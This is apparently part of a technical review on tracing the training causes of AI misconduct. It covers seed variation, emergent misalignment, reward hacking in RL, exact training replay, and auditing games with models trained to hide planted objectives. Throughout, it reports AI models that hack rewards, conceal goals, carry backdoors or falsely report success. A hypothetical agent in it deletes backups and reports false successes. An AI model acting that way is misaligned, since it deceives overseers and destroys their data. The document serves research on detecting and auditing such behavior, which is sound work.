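To find out why a model complied with one specific request, an investigator should therefore repeat the later training from the archived pretraining checkpoint, which the company in the backup incident has. A model that was pretrained again might refuse the request for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. However, the models in these experiments had no reinforcement learning, which could make repeated runs differ more.

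Fine-tuning on harmless material can also make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests, by an amount that varies with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on ordinary questions and answers, with five seeds per condition, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each trained model fulfilled. The share rose in every condition. In the most variable condition, it ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds. The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which alone should produce an average gap of less than 5 points between the highest and lowest of five such scores. Training probably contributed the rest, although this was the widest gap of many, so chance may have contributed more than average.

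Other experiments found little variation. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three recipes on an 8-billion-weight model. The rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests never differed by more than 2.3 points between seeds. Needless refusals of harmless requests varied more, by up to 8 points on one test, but the training data under study had much larger effects than the seeds. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a training method intended to make a model's safety depend less on the prompt template. Over three seeds, the method cut measured sensitivity to the template from 23.8 ± 2.4 to 11.9 ± 1.0. These spreads are too small for the two sets of three runs to have overlapped. So safety behavior is not always less repeatable than capability, and a strong enough cause has a visible effect in every run.

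### Emergent misalignment across seeds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, in which narrow fine-tuning produces broad misconduct, is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it did not arise when models were fine-tuned on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The rate of malicious answers depended heavily on the questions. It was about 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

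Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report those two rates in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, which examines how reliably the effect recurs. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and again on secure code, with two seeds for nearly every model. Each model completed 240 sentences three times, and another model graded the completions from 0 to 10. The table gives the secure-trained model's average score minus the insecure-trained model's, so a positive number means insecure code made the model worse.

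| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
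| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

Schreiber and Goldstein classify the top two models as consistently misaligned and the next three as misaligned on only one seed. Six models, including the last one in the table, never showed the effect, and one had results for a single seed.

The count of three overstates how much the seeds disagreed, because a result can be significant on one seed and not on the other even when the two barely differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9. The gap between its two seeds is 0.95, with a standard error of 1.4, so there is no evidence that they differ. The clearest disagreement is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. Its seeds are 0.70 apart, with a standard error of 0.25, so training on insecure code seems to have made one copy slightly worse and the other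 slightly better.

Each p-value compares only one model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. A small value indicates that those two models differ, but two models trained on the same secure code with different seeds might differ too. An investigator therefore could not determine whether the insecure code was responsible by collecting more completions from the first two models.

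Results were more uniform when the training data had a stronger effect. Insecure code produced significant misalignment in 7 of 23 combinations of model and seed, whereas reckless medical advice produced it in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, partly because the medical data resembled the test questions, many of which were about harm and safety. The timing also varied between seeds. When trained on insecure code, Qwen3-235B remained acceptable through step 24 of 40 with one seed but only through step 12 with the other, so an investigator would need several checkpoints from within fine-tuning to see when the change occurred.

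### What single-seed studies leave out

Many studies of emergent misalignment train each model once. The broadest of these, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), introduces a benchmark called EMERGE. The study covers eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, or 104 combinations, with 3,202 test items, ten responses to each free-form prompt, and two graders. This design measures each finished model carefully, and it showed that models with the same overall rate of misconduct can misbehave in quite different ways. But the study trained each combination with only one seed. Error bars based on the responses can reflect the choice of prompts and random sampling, but not how much the result would change if someone trained the model again. A moderate difference between two combinations might therefore come from the seed.

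Twelve of the 13 datasets have a harmless counterpart with the same prompts and better answers. Domingues and colleagues trained each pair of models with the same seed and settings, and conclude that training randomness cannot explain a difference within a pair. That conclusion is too strong, because the two runs share a starting point and data order but train on different examples from the first step, and far smaller differences are enough to make runs diverge. Models trained on the harmless datasets showed almost no misalignment, so ordinary fine-tuning seldom produces a large shift on this benchmark by chance. Using other measures, *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on tasks that were not necessarily harmful still made models riskier on average in many categories, although copyright behavior improved. An investigator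 therefore needs a comparison group trained without the suspect data, and cannot assume that its rate of misconduct would be zero.

Reporting only an average over several seeds also hides the variation. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments three times and gives the mean. A mean rate of 20 percent could come from three models at 20 percent, or from one at 60 and two at zero. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) excludes runs in which the initial fine-tuning failed to make the model misaligned. That is reasonable for studying what happens to misaligned models afterwards, but an investigator would want to know how many runs failed. Across the range of setups in the remaining runs, two of the follow-up treatments reduced emergent misalignment in about three-quarters of cases and increased it in the rest.

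### How fragile the effect is

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on a narrow task without causing broad misconduct. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which vary the step size during training. No schedule clearly improved conduct without raising training loss. Some runs looked better at first, but the differences shrank steadily as the researchers collected more responses, as one would expect if they were mostly sampling noise. The experiment changed the schedule and not the seed, so it is only indirect evidence about run-to-run variation.

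Seemingly minor features of the training data, such as answer length, can affect whether a model becomes misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further bad advice did not bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, bad advice could misalign the model again. An investigator who replaces suspect data with clean data could similarly attribute an effect of length to the removal of harmful content.

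Misaligned behavior also varies with the training method. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, whose capacity depends on a setting called the rank. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), raising the rank from 1 to 64 reduced the share of a model's coherent prose responses that were misaligned from 15.8 to 3.1 percent. This pattern held at 32 billion weights but not at smaller sizes. Retraining a smaller model, or the same model with a method that uses less compute, could therefore hide the effect of the suspect data or produce an effect that the original training did not.

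Inspecting a model's weights may not remove the need for retraining. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three small models, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked the attention heads by how far each moved the model toward misaligned answers, and three heads were in the top five for all three models. Finding those heads active in a deployed model would therefore not reveal which kind of data had misaligned it. They did only one training run per dataset, so they could not test whether the same heads would emerge under other seeds.

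### Reward hacking in repeated reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning runs can also vary because a model can be rewarded for a trick only after it has tried it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 attempts at first exploits a flaw in the tests, and training makes 256 attempts per step. Each step then has about a 2.5 percent chance of finding the flaw, by the formula used earlier for rare behavior. If the rate stayed constant until the flaw was found, half of all runs would have found it by about step 27, but 1 in 20 would have found it by step 2, and 1 in 20 would still not have found it by step 117. Once a model finds the flaw, the reward makes similar attempts more common, so a chance discovery early on can alter the rest of training.

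*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured how much real runs differ, using 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with models of 0.6 and 4 billion weights. In most of the runs, the prompt mentioned but did not show a function that would test the solution. A model could collect the full reward by writing its own version of the function that accepted anything. Getting a reward in an unintended way like this is called reward hacking. The researchers recorded its onset, the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

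For eight recipes, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times each. They repeatedly split the ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of hacking in one group to predict the median in the other. The prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average and, for one recipe, by 44.5 percent. Another recipe, with a lower learning rate, had no error, probably because hacking did not take over in most of its runs, since the onset for any run that never reached the threshold counted as the last step.

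If a developer stops training at a fixed step, differences in when reward hacking begins lead to differences in how the final models behave. Suppose hacking begins anywhere between steps 100 and 160, and training ends at step 130. Some seeds will produce a model that mostly cheats and others a model that mostly does not, although the reward had the same flaw in every run. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a structural result of optimizing an imperfect reward, not an accident of particular training choices. That argument is compatible with the variation between seeds if the flaw makes hacking likely and chance determines when it starts.

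The order of the tasks also had a large effect. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orders of the same programming problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary orders. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives did. The simulator learned from ten runs of the smaller model, and its predictions of the median onset for the larger one were off by 11.3 percent, less than half the error of predicting from five real runs. An investigator who can't do many full retraining runs might use such a simulator to choose which causes to test. It covers only tasks from the same pool as its reference runs, so it would need new data for a different kind of misconduct.

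There is less evidence on other misconduct during reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked deception in two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini during training. Deception rose in the version that learned to cheat on programming tests and fell in the baseline. Comparing two versions cannot show how often other training runs would produce the same results.

The cause may also lie in an earlier training stage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could learn reward hacking from fine-tuning data when as little as 1 percent of the examples contained it, and return to it during later reinforcement learning. In the backup incident, the developer might repeat reinforcement learning from the fine-tuning checkpoint with a corrected reward and still get false reports. That result would not rule out the original reward as a cause,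 because both it and the fine-tuning data could have contributed.

### Separating training from sampling and grading

When retrained models show different rates of misconduct, some of the difference comes from measuring each model with a limited number of responses. If the investigator collects $n$ responses from each model and the average rate is $p$, the variance between the measured rates is roughly

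$$s^2 \approx \sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' true rates. Suppose the investigator retrains the server agent five times, collects 100 responses from each copy, and finds false reports in 20 percent of responses on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between copies. Sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of 4 points, so the estimate of $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is $\sqrt{5^2-4^2}=3$ points. Collecting 10,000 responses per copy would nearly eliminate the variation from sampling but leave the variation from training unchanged. Five training runs give only a rough estimate of the variation from training, and improving it requires more runs.

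Grading errors are harder to subtract. Chang and colleagues' automatic grader missed many refusals and gave an average failure rate of 53 percent, while a check of its labels suggested 28 percent. An error that affects all models equally mostly distorts the measured failure rate, rather than the differences between models. Errors are more dangerous if the suspect data change the style of the answers, such as their length, and this makes the grader less accurate for one group than for the other. Chang and colleagues tested for this kind of problem by labeling 1,200 responses themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and the difference between pretraining runs remained.

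### How many retrained models an investigator needs

Suppose the developer retrains the server agent five times with the suspect data and five times without it. Before training begins, the investigator sets a limit on false reports, and any model that exceeds it counts as misbehaving. Four of the five models trained with the data exceed the limit, as does one of the five trained without it.

Fisher's exact test measures how surprising this would be if the data made no difference. In that case, the same five models would have misbehaved whichever group they were in. There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten models misbehave. In 25 of them, four belong to the group with the suspect data, and in one, all five do:

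$$p = \frac{\binom{5}{4}\binom{5}{1}+\binom{5}{5}\binom{5}{0}}{\binom{10}{5}} = \frac{25+1}{252} \approx 0.10$$

So a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in ten. The test is one-sided because the investigator asks only whether the data made misconduct more common.

| Misbehaved with the suspect data | Misbehaved without it | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.05 |
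| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.024 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.004 |

Small experiments often miss real causes. If the data raised the chance of a misbehaving model from 20 to 80 percent, five runs of each kind would give a p-value below 0.05 only 38 percent of the time, and ten of each would do so about 81 percent of the time. One of Deng and colleagues' runs with the 4-billion-weight model took about 49 GPU-hours, so 20 runs would take nearly 1,000. That is feasible for a small model, but few developers could train a frontier model 20 times.

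If a developer retrains once with the suspect data and gets a well-behaved model, the data could still be harmful. With the same rates, a harmful dataset would produce a well-behaved model one time in five, compared with four times in five for a harmless one. An investigator who began with even odds should therefore still put the chance that the data are harmful at 20 percent. If the data raised the rate of misaligned models only from 0 to 30 percent, that chance would be 41 percent. Ruling out an effect of that size with 95 percent confidence would take nine well-behaved models in a row.

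If retraining once without the suspect data produces a well-behaved model, that is equally weak evidence that the data caused the misbehavior. If only half of the runs with the data misbehave, the model might have behaved well even with the data.

Even a convincing result is about the recipe, and the investigator also wants to know about the model that deleted the backups. Suppose 80 percent of models trained with the data misbehave and 20 percent of those trained without it do. If the data never prevent misconduct, they account for a share of the misbehaving models equal to

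$$\frac{0.80-0.20}{0.80} = 0.75$$

There would then be a 75 percent chance that this model misbehaved because of the data, and a 25 percent chance that it would have misbehaved anyway.

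## Demonstrations that a training run can be replayed exactly

An investigator can retrain a model repeatedly to learn what a recipe tends to produce. This cannot establish that a particular set of weights came from the data and code the developer declared, because retraining normally ends in different weights even when the declaration is true. If the run can be replayed exactly, repeating it with the same data and code produces identical weights, bit for bit, so any difference is evidence of an error or a false declaration.

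### Why approximate checks fell short

Early methods tried to verify training without exact replay. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that trainers save checkpoints so that a verifier can repeat some of the training between them, accepting small differences in the weights. The aim was to let someone who claims ownership of a model prove that they did the work of training it. The paper considers several ways to cheat, including submitting an invalid record that still passes verification. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then demonstrated attacks that worked across different verifier settings and needed a fraction of the computation of earlier attacks. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

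In an incident, it usually matters more which data produced the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to the examples it has just seen. A verifier can therefore test a checkpoint for traces of the data that supposedly came just before it. The test catches many false declarations, but it is statistical. Donaghy and colleagues object that it could miss the few examples needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

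Cryptographic proofs offer certainty but require an impractical amount of computation. According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), computing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving one training step of a model with 125 million weights took about 15 minutes.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make different types of GPU produce exactly the same training results. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers and rounds the intermediate results to 32 bits. This usually removes the small differences between GPUs, but it can fail when a value lies close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. In those cases, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way when replaying the run. With this log, three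 types of Nvidia GPU produced identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

Arun and colleagues removed the need for a log by fixing the order of the arithmetic with a library called RepOps. They also designed a method, which takes little computation, for settling disputes between two parties who claim to have done the same training but got different weights. Each party divides the run into, say, 20 segments and sends a referee a hash of the state at the end of each. The referee finds the first segment where the hashes differ, and both parties repeat only that segment with finer divisions. In a run of 80,000 steps, the search narrows to 4,000 steps, then 200, then 10, then one, and each party repeats only about 5 percent of the training. The referee then recomputes the first operation in that step on which the parties disagree. If one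 party is honest, this shows that the other's result is wrong. An investigator whose replay did not match the developer's could use the same search to see whether the difference began with an altered batch or a chip error.

### What has to be the same

The 2025 version of RepOps worked on one GPU at a time. Donaghy and colleagues extended it to a cluster to train Open-1B, and had to remove every difference that could change even a single bit.

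Training depends on the order of addition just as inference does, so RepOps uses one order on every chip, even where another would be faster. Chips also differ in how they compute a × b + c. Some multiply, round, add and round again, while a fused multiply-add rounds only once. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. A fused multiply-add subtracts 5.60 from the unrounded 5.6088, which leaves 0.0088. Compilers use whichever method suits the chip, so RepOps disallows fusion on every chip. Division causes a similar problem, because Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three digits, 2 ÷ 3 becomes 2 × 0.333 = 0.666 instead of 0.667. Open-1B's software uses the reciprocal for every average, on all hardware.

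Subnormal numbers are values too close to zero to fit in a format's normal range. Ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default, but Apple GPUs replace them with zero. RepOps therefore sets them to zero on all chips. It also replaces the usual random-number generators, whose output depends on how the chip divides the work. It computes the number at position $i$ directly from the seed and $i$, so any chip can produce any part of the sequence by itself.

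In a cluster, each GPU computes a gradient from its own share of the batch, and the machines then add these gradients together. The standard communication library chooses the order of addition to suit the number of machines and their connections. Open-1B trained on six machines with eight GPUs each. Its software adds the gradients within a machine in the order of the GPUs' numbers, then combines the six machines' totals in pairs:

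$$\bigl((g_1+g_2)+(g_3+g_4)\bigr)+(g_5+g_6)$$

A single computer can repeat this by working through the 48 shares one after another and combining them in the same pattern.

The data also have to arrive in the same order whatever the size of the cluster. Open-1B's software arranges all the text into one sequence of windows of 4,097 tokens, using only the seed and the list of files. With $R$ GPUs, window $m$ goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when $m$ is divided by $R$. Window 30 goes to GPU 30 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 6 in a cluster of eight, but it belongs to the same training step in both. Engineers can therefore continue training on fewer machines after a failure without changing the data order.

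### Open-1B and its audit

Gensyn released Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, in September 2026. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, and published the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. The hash covers the batch, the gradients, the weights and the optimizer's state, so a match confirms that a replayed step used the same data and produced the same result. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times. After each restart, the team repeated some steps from the latest checkpoint and compared the new hashes with the originals.

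To audit a step, an auditor runs Gensyn's program on one machine with an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100 GPU would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and more than two years to replay the whole run. They propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps. To check a step between two checkpoints, an auditor must first replay the steps since the earlier checkpoint.

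Spot checks are much less effective here than for a log with many false records, because a single falsified step might be enough to plant a backdoor. If auditors checked half of the steps at random, they would have a 50% chance of finding the falsified one. Checking every step means replaying about 810 stretches of 100 steps, and each stretch takes roughly a day on one H100.

Gensyn also wrote RepOps, the proprietary library that both the training and the audit depend on, and it has a commercial interest in the method. Gensyn's *Verde*, a page about the earlier system, describes a market where anyone can rent out computing power, which therefore needs a way to verify the work of untrusted suppliers. A hash match is still good evidence, since auditors can obtain it on their own machines. But it only confirms that two computers followed the same instructions, which may be wrong. In an earlier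 run, a faulty attention kernel set part of the gradient to zero. The team found the bug while investigating why gradients kept growing after about 116 billion tokens. An exact replay of that run would have reproduced the bug, and the hashes would still have matched.

The speed penalty was large. Donaghy and colleagues compared several versions of the same training on all 48 GPUs:

| Version | Tokens per second | Time relative to PyTorch |
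|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash of every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |

They summarize the slowdown as about a factor of five, which corresponds to the third row. That figure excludes hashing and benefits from faster 8-bit arithmetic. At equal precision on a single machine, the slowdown was a factor of 12.2. The gap narrowed on more machines partly because the slow network between them delayed PyTorch more. Hashing took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step, and Gensyn expects to eliminate nearly all of that by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

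The 8-bit arithmetic also affected the model's loss, which by the end of training had drifted about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data in the same order. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, an open model trained on ten times as many tokens, scored 31.9. Open-1B shows that exact replay works across different chips, but few commercial developers would accept the drawbacks.

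### Cheaper determinism on the developer's own machines

A developer that only needs to replay training on its own hardware can avoid most of this overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels that add minimal overhead to a much larger training system. Training is harder to make deterministic than inference because the usual kernels for computing gradients rely on atomic additions. DeepSeek gives each GPU core a separate buffer for its part of the attention gradients, then adds the buffers in a fixed order. When several GPUs send data for the same expert in a mixture-of-experts model, the software sets the order of the tokens beforehand.

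DeepSeek's stated purpose is debugging, for example tracing the numerical cause of a sudden spike in the loss. An outside auditor would need DeepSeek's data, software and hardware to repeat the run. The kernels also belong in the archive, because two deterministic versions of the same kernel can give different bits, as Yang and colleagues point out.

To replay a reinforcement learning run exactly, the server that generates the model's attempts must also be reproducible. In September 2025, LMSYS combined SGLang's deterministic mode with slime, an open-source program for reinforcement learning, and trained Qwen3-8B twice. The two training curves were identical. In preliminary tests, the generated text and the loss had matched for the first iterations. Making the whole run reproducible also required an older attention kernel, a fixed communication pattern between GPUs, and deterministic settings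 in the training software. At that time, the method did not support mixture-of-experts models and did not work reliably when each matrix was split among more than two GPUs.

The server and the training program must also compute matching probabilities, because the trainer weights each token by the ratio of the probabilities from the two programs. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run on a model with 1.7 billion weights in which these probabilities matched bit for bit, and Xin and colleagues list four other systems that achieve this. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the probabilities matched even though the server split each matrix among several GPUs and the trainer did not. With such a system, an investigator could use the training program to check the probabilities that the server recorded.

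### Live tools, late attempts and model graders

Reinforcement learning for agents remains much harder to repeat. *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, documents a deterministic mode for verl, another open-source program. As of June 2026, the mode typically reduced throughput by 10 to 30 percent and worked only if the model responded once per task. When the model uses tools over several turns, the tools take a different amount of time on each run, so requests reach the server in a different order. Hu and colleagues consider this inherent in such training. A live tool can also return a different result the second time.

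Many large systems now update the weights without waiting for every attempt to finish. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the median attempt took about 12 minutes, but in roughly one training step in five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. On average, the tokens came from weights five updates behind the current ones. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that deliberately runs several versions of the weights at once, which its developers used to train a model with about 500 billion weights. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which the server can switch to newer weights halfway through an attempt, so no single checkpoint could reproduce the whole text. To regenerate these attempts, an investigator would need to know which weights produced each token.

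Exact replay is also harder when the grader is itself a model. In verl's deterministic mode, a separate grading model has to process one request at a time, which can reduce throughput much further. DeepSeek-V4 grades its own attempts at tasks that can't be checked with simple rules, and reinforcement learning trains its grading along with its other skills. The grader therefore changes during the run, and repeating a grade requires the version that gave it.

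Developers can avoid most of these problems by recording the attempts instead of regenerating them. An update depends on the tokens, their recorded probabilities, the rewards and the order in which the trainer received them. An investigator who has these, plus the starting checkpoint and deterministic training software, can repeat the updates without running any tools, servers or graders. For mixture-of-experts models, the record should also include which experts processed each token. The Beam and Composer 2 systems already record and reuse this information during training.

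DeepSeek collects much of the material needed for a replay for other reasons. It logs every token as the model writes it, so that interrupted attempts can continue. Restarting them would favor short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek also logs every command and result in its agents' test environments. These logs help an investigator only if the company keeps them after training. The investigator would also want to recompute the probabilities for a sample of attempts, since a replay of the updates alone would not reveal that someone had altered the text beforehand.

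### Proof of which data and code produced the weights

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) compares training that can be replayed exactly to reproducible builds, a software practice that lets anyone compile published source code and get an identical program. Hatta argues that without an equivalent for AI, outsiders cannot verify that a model's weights came from the published code and data, even if the developer releases everything.

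An exact replay can rule out undisclosed training data if it covers every step from the initial weights to the deployed model, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any compression of the weights. Gensyn's audit covers only pretraining. The company in the backup incident could not replay even the later stages of its training, because its checkpoints lack the optimizer's state and it discarded the attempts from reinforcement learning. If it could, and the result matched the deployed model, investigators would know that whatever in training taught the agent to report false successes must be somewhere in the archive.

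The declared training data can be harmful even if the replay matches. A dishonest developer could also train with many seeds and release the run that happened to produce a hidden flaw, and every step would still match. Choi and colleagues' procedure defends against this by letting the trainer commit verifiably to a seed.

### Removing one batch

Exact replay also lets an investigator change one element of training and keep the rest fixed. Suppose an investigator suspects the batch at step 60,050 of a run like Open-1B's. The investigator replays training from the checkpoint at step 60,000, checks the hashes up to the suspect batch, skips that batch's update and continues to the end. The later batches must keep their original places, because moving each one forward would change the data order as well. The investigator can then compare the result with the original run, without rounding differences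 between machines affecting the comparison.

Right after the skipped update, the weights differ from the originals only by that batch's contribution. But Summers and Dinneen found that training can amplify even a one-bit difference, so the finished branch is only one of the models that training might have produced without the batch.

Suppose the original agent reports false successes in 30 percent of tasks, and the branch trained without the batch does so in 12 percent. The batch caused the difference in the literal sense that this run would have ended in a more honest model without it. Almost anything in the training data could count as a cause in that sense, since skipping a batch of cooking recipes might have given 14 percent, and flipping one bit might have given 10.

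Repeating the branch adds no information, because an exact replay gives 12 percent every time. The investigator has to introduce variation deliberately. For instance, they could run ten branches with the batch and ten without it, shuffle the remaining data differently in each, and compare the two groups as in any other retraining experiment. All 20 branches can start from the same checkpoint, but together they take as many steps as five full training runs. Branches that start later take fewer steps. Their results may also vary less, since Chang and colleagues found less variation among models that shared a pretraining run.

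A few runs can be enough to find a cause if the effect is far larger than the usual variation. In an early version of Open-1B, the gradients in the first block of the network grew to thousands of times their normal size after about 2,000 steps. Donaghy and colleagues changed the suspected causes one by one, including the attention kernel, the data sampler and the learning rate. The problem disappeared only when they replaced the 8-bit linear layers with 16-bit ones.

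### The cost of keeping checkpoints

Besides each weight, a resumable checkpoint holds the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps for it. If all three numbers are in 32-bit format, each takes 4 bytes, so a model with $N$ weights needs

$$12N \text{ bytes}$$

This comes to about 19 GB for a model with 1.61 billion weights and 12 TB for one with a trillion. Open-1B itself stores its weights in 16 bits and needs only 10 bytes per weight, or about 16 GB. The table assumes 12 bytes and a run of 80,957 steps:

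| Checkpoint every | 1.61 billion weights | 1 trillion weights | Most steps to replay to reach any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 16 TB | 9,700 TB | 99 |
| 1,000 steps | 1.6 TB | 970 TB | 999 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.15 TB | 96 TB | 9,999 |

With exact replay, a developer can save storage by keeping fewer checkpoints and recomputing the states between them when needed. At Open-1B's typical speed, the original cluster could recover any state in at most 46 minutes if checkpoints were 100 steps apart, or about three days if they were 10,000 steps apart. Without exact replay, the states between checkpoints are lost, and repeating the run can only produce similar ones. The hashes of all the steps take up very little space compared with the checkpoints.

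Recorded attempts from reinforcement learning also take little storage. A run with a million attempts of 50,000 tokens each would need 400 GB if the developer stored 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability. That is one-thirtieth the size of a checkpoint for a trillion-weight model.

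## Tests in which investigators look for a planted cause

An exact replay can prove that the cause of a behavior is somewhere in the archive, but an investigator still has to find it. To test whether investigators can, researchers plant a cause themselves. In these tests, called auditing games, one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another team examines the model without being told what was planted. Because the organizers know the cause, they can measure how often investigators find it and which artifacts help.

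### One motive behind dozens of habits

The game that later researchers have reused most comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues. Their target model had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other odd habits, all stemming from the same objective. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers planted the objective in a public replica by training Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents and demonstrations of the habits, then training it not to disclose the objective.

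*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective in the original model. More human results are hard to get because people who have learned the answer cannot play again. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to automated investigators, which can start afresh any number of times. Each was a language model that could chat with the target, inspect its internal values and run a semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent. Both the search and the inspection tools were key to finding the objective. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on an unfamiliar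 case.

Anthropic later repeated the game without the training data, and agents with the usual inspection tools won less than 3 percent of the time. Anthropic explains that those tools had worked in earlier experiments by leading the investigator to the misaligned training data. With a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, agents won 12 to 15 percent of the time. That is close to the 13 percent from 2025, but the second experiment used an adapted version of the task and took place ten months later, so it doesn't show that the tool can replace the data.

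A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. One turns the model's internal values at a token into a short English text, and the other tries to rebuild those values from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can do this without being a correct explanation, because it only has to identify the internal state, as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. The tool's developers, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the texts often contain invented details but usually get the general theme right. They put more trust in claims that recur at neighboring tokens and check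 important ones by other methods. Investigators should likewise treat such a text as a hypothesis and test it, for instance by resampling.

### Fourteen behaviors in 56 models

A test with one planted objective cannot show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, they trained one copy of the model on 6,000 conversations (half of them ordinary) and another on 40,000 documents describing the behavior. They then made two versions of each copy, using different methods to train the model not to describe its behavior when asked, for a total of 56 models. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any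 guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator has begun | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Altering internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

For the three most successful techniques, another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without those prompts, the techniques did no better than chat alone.

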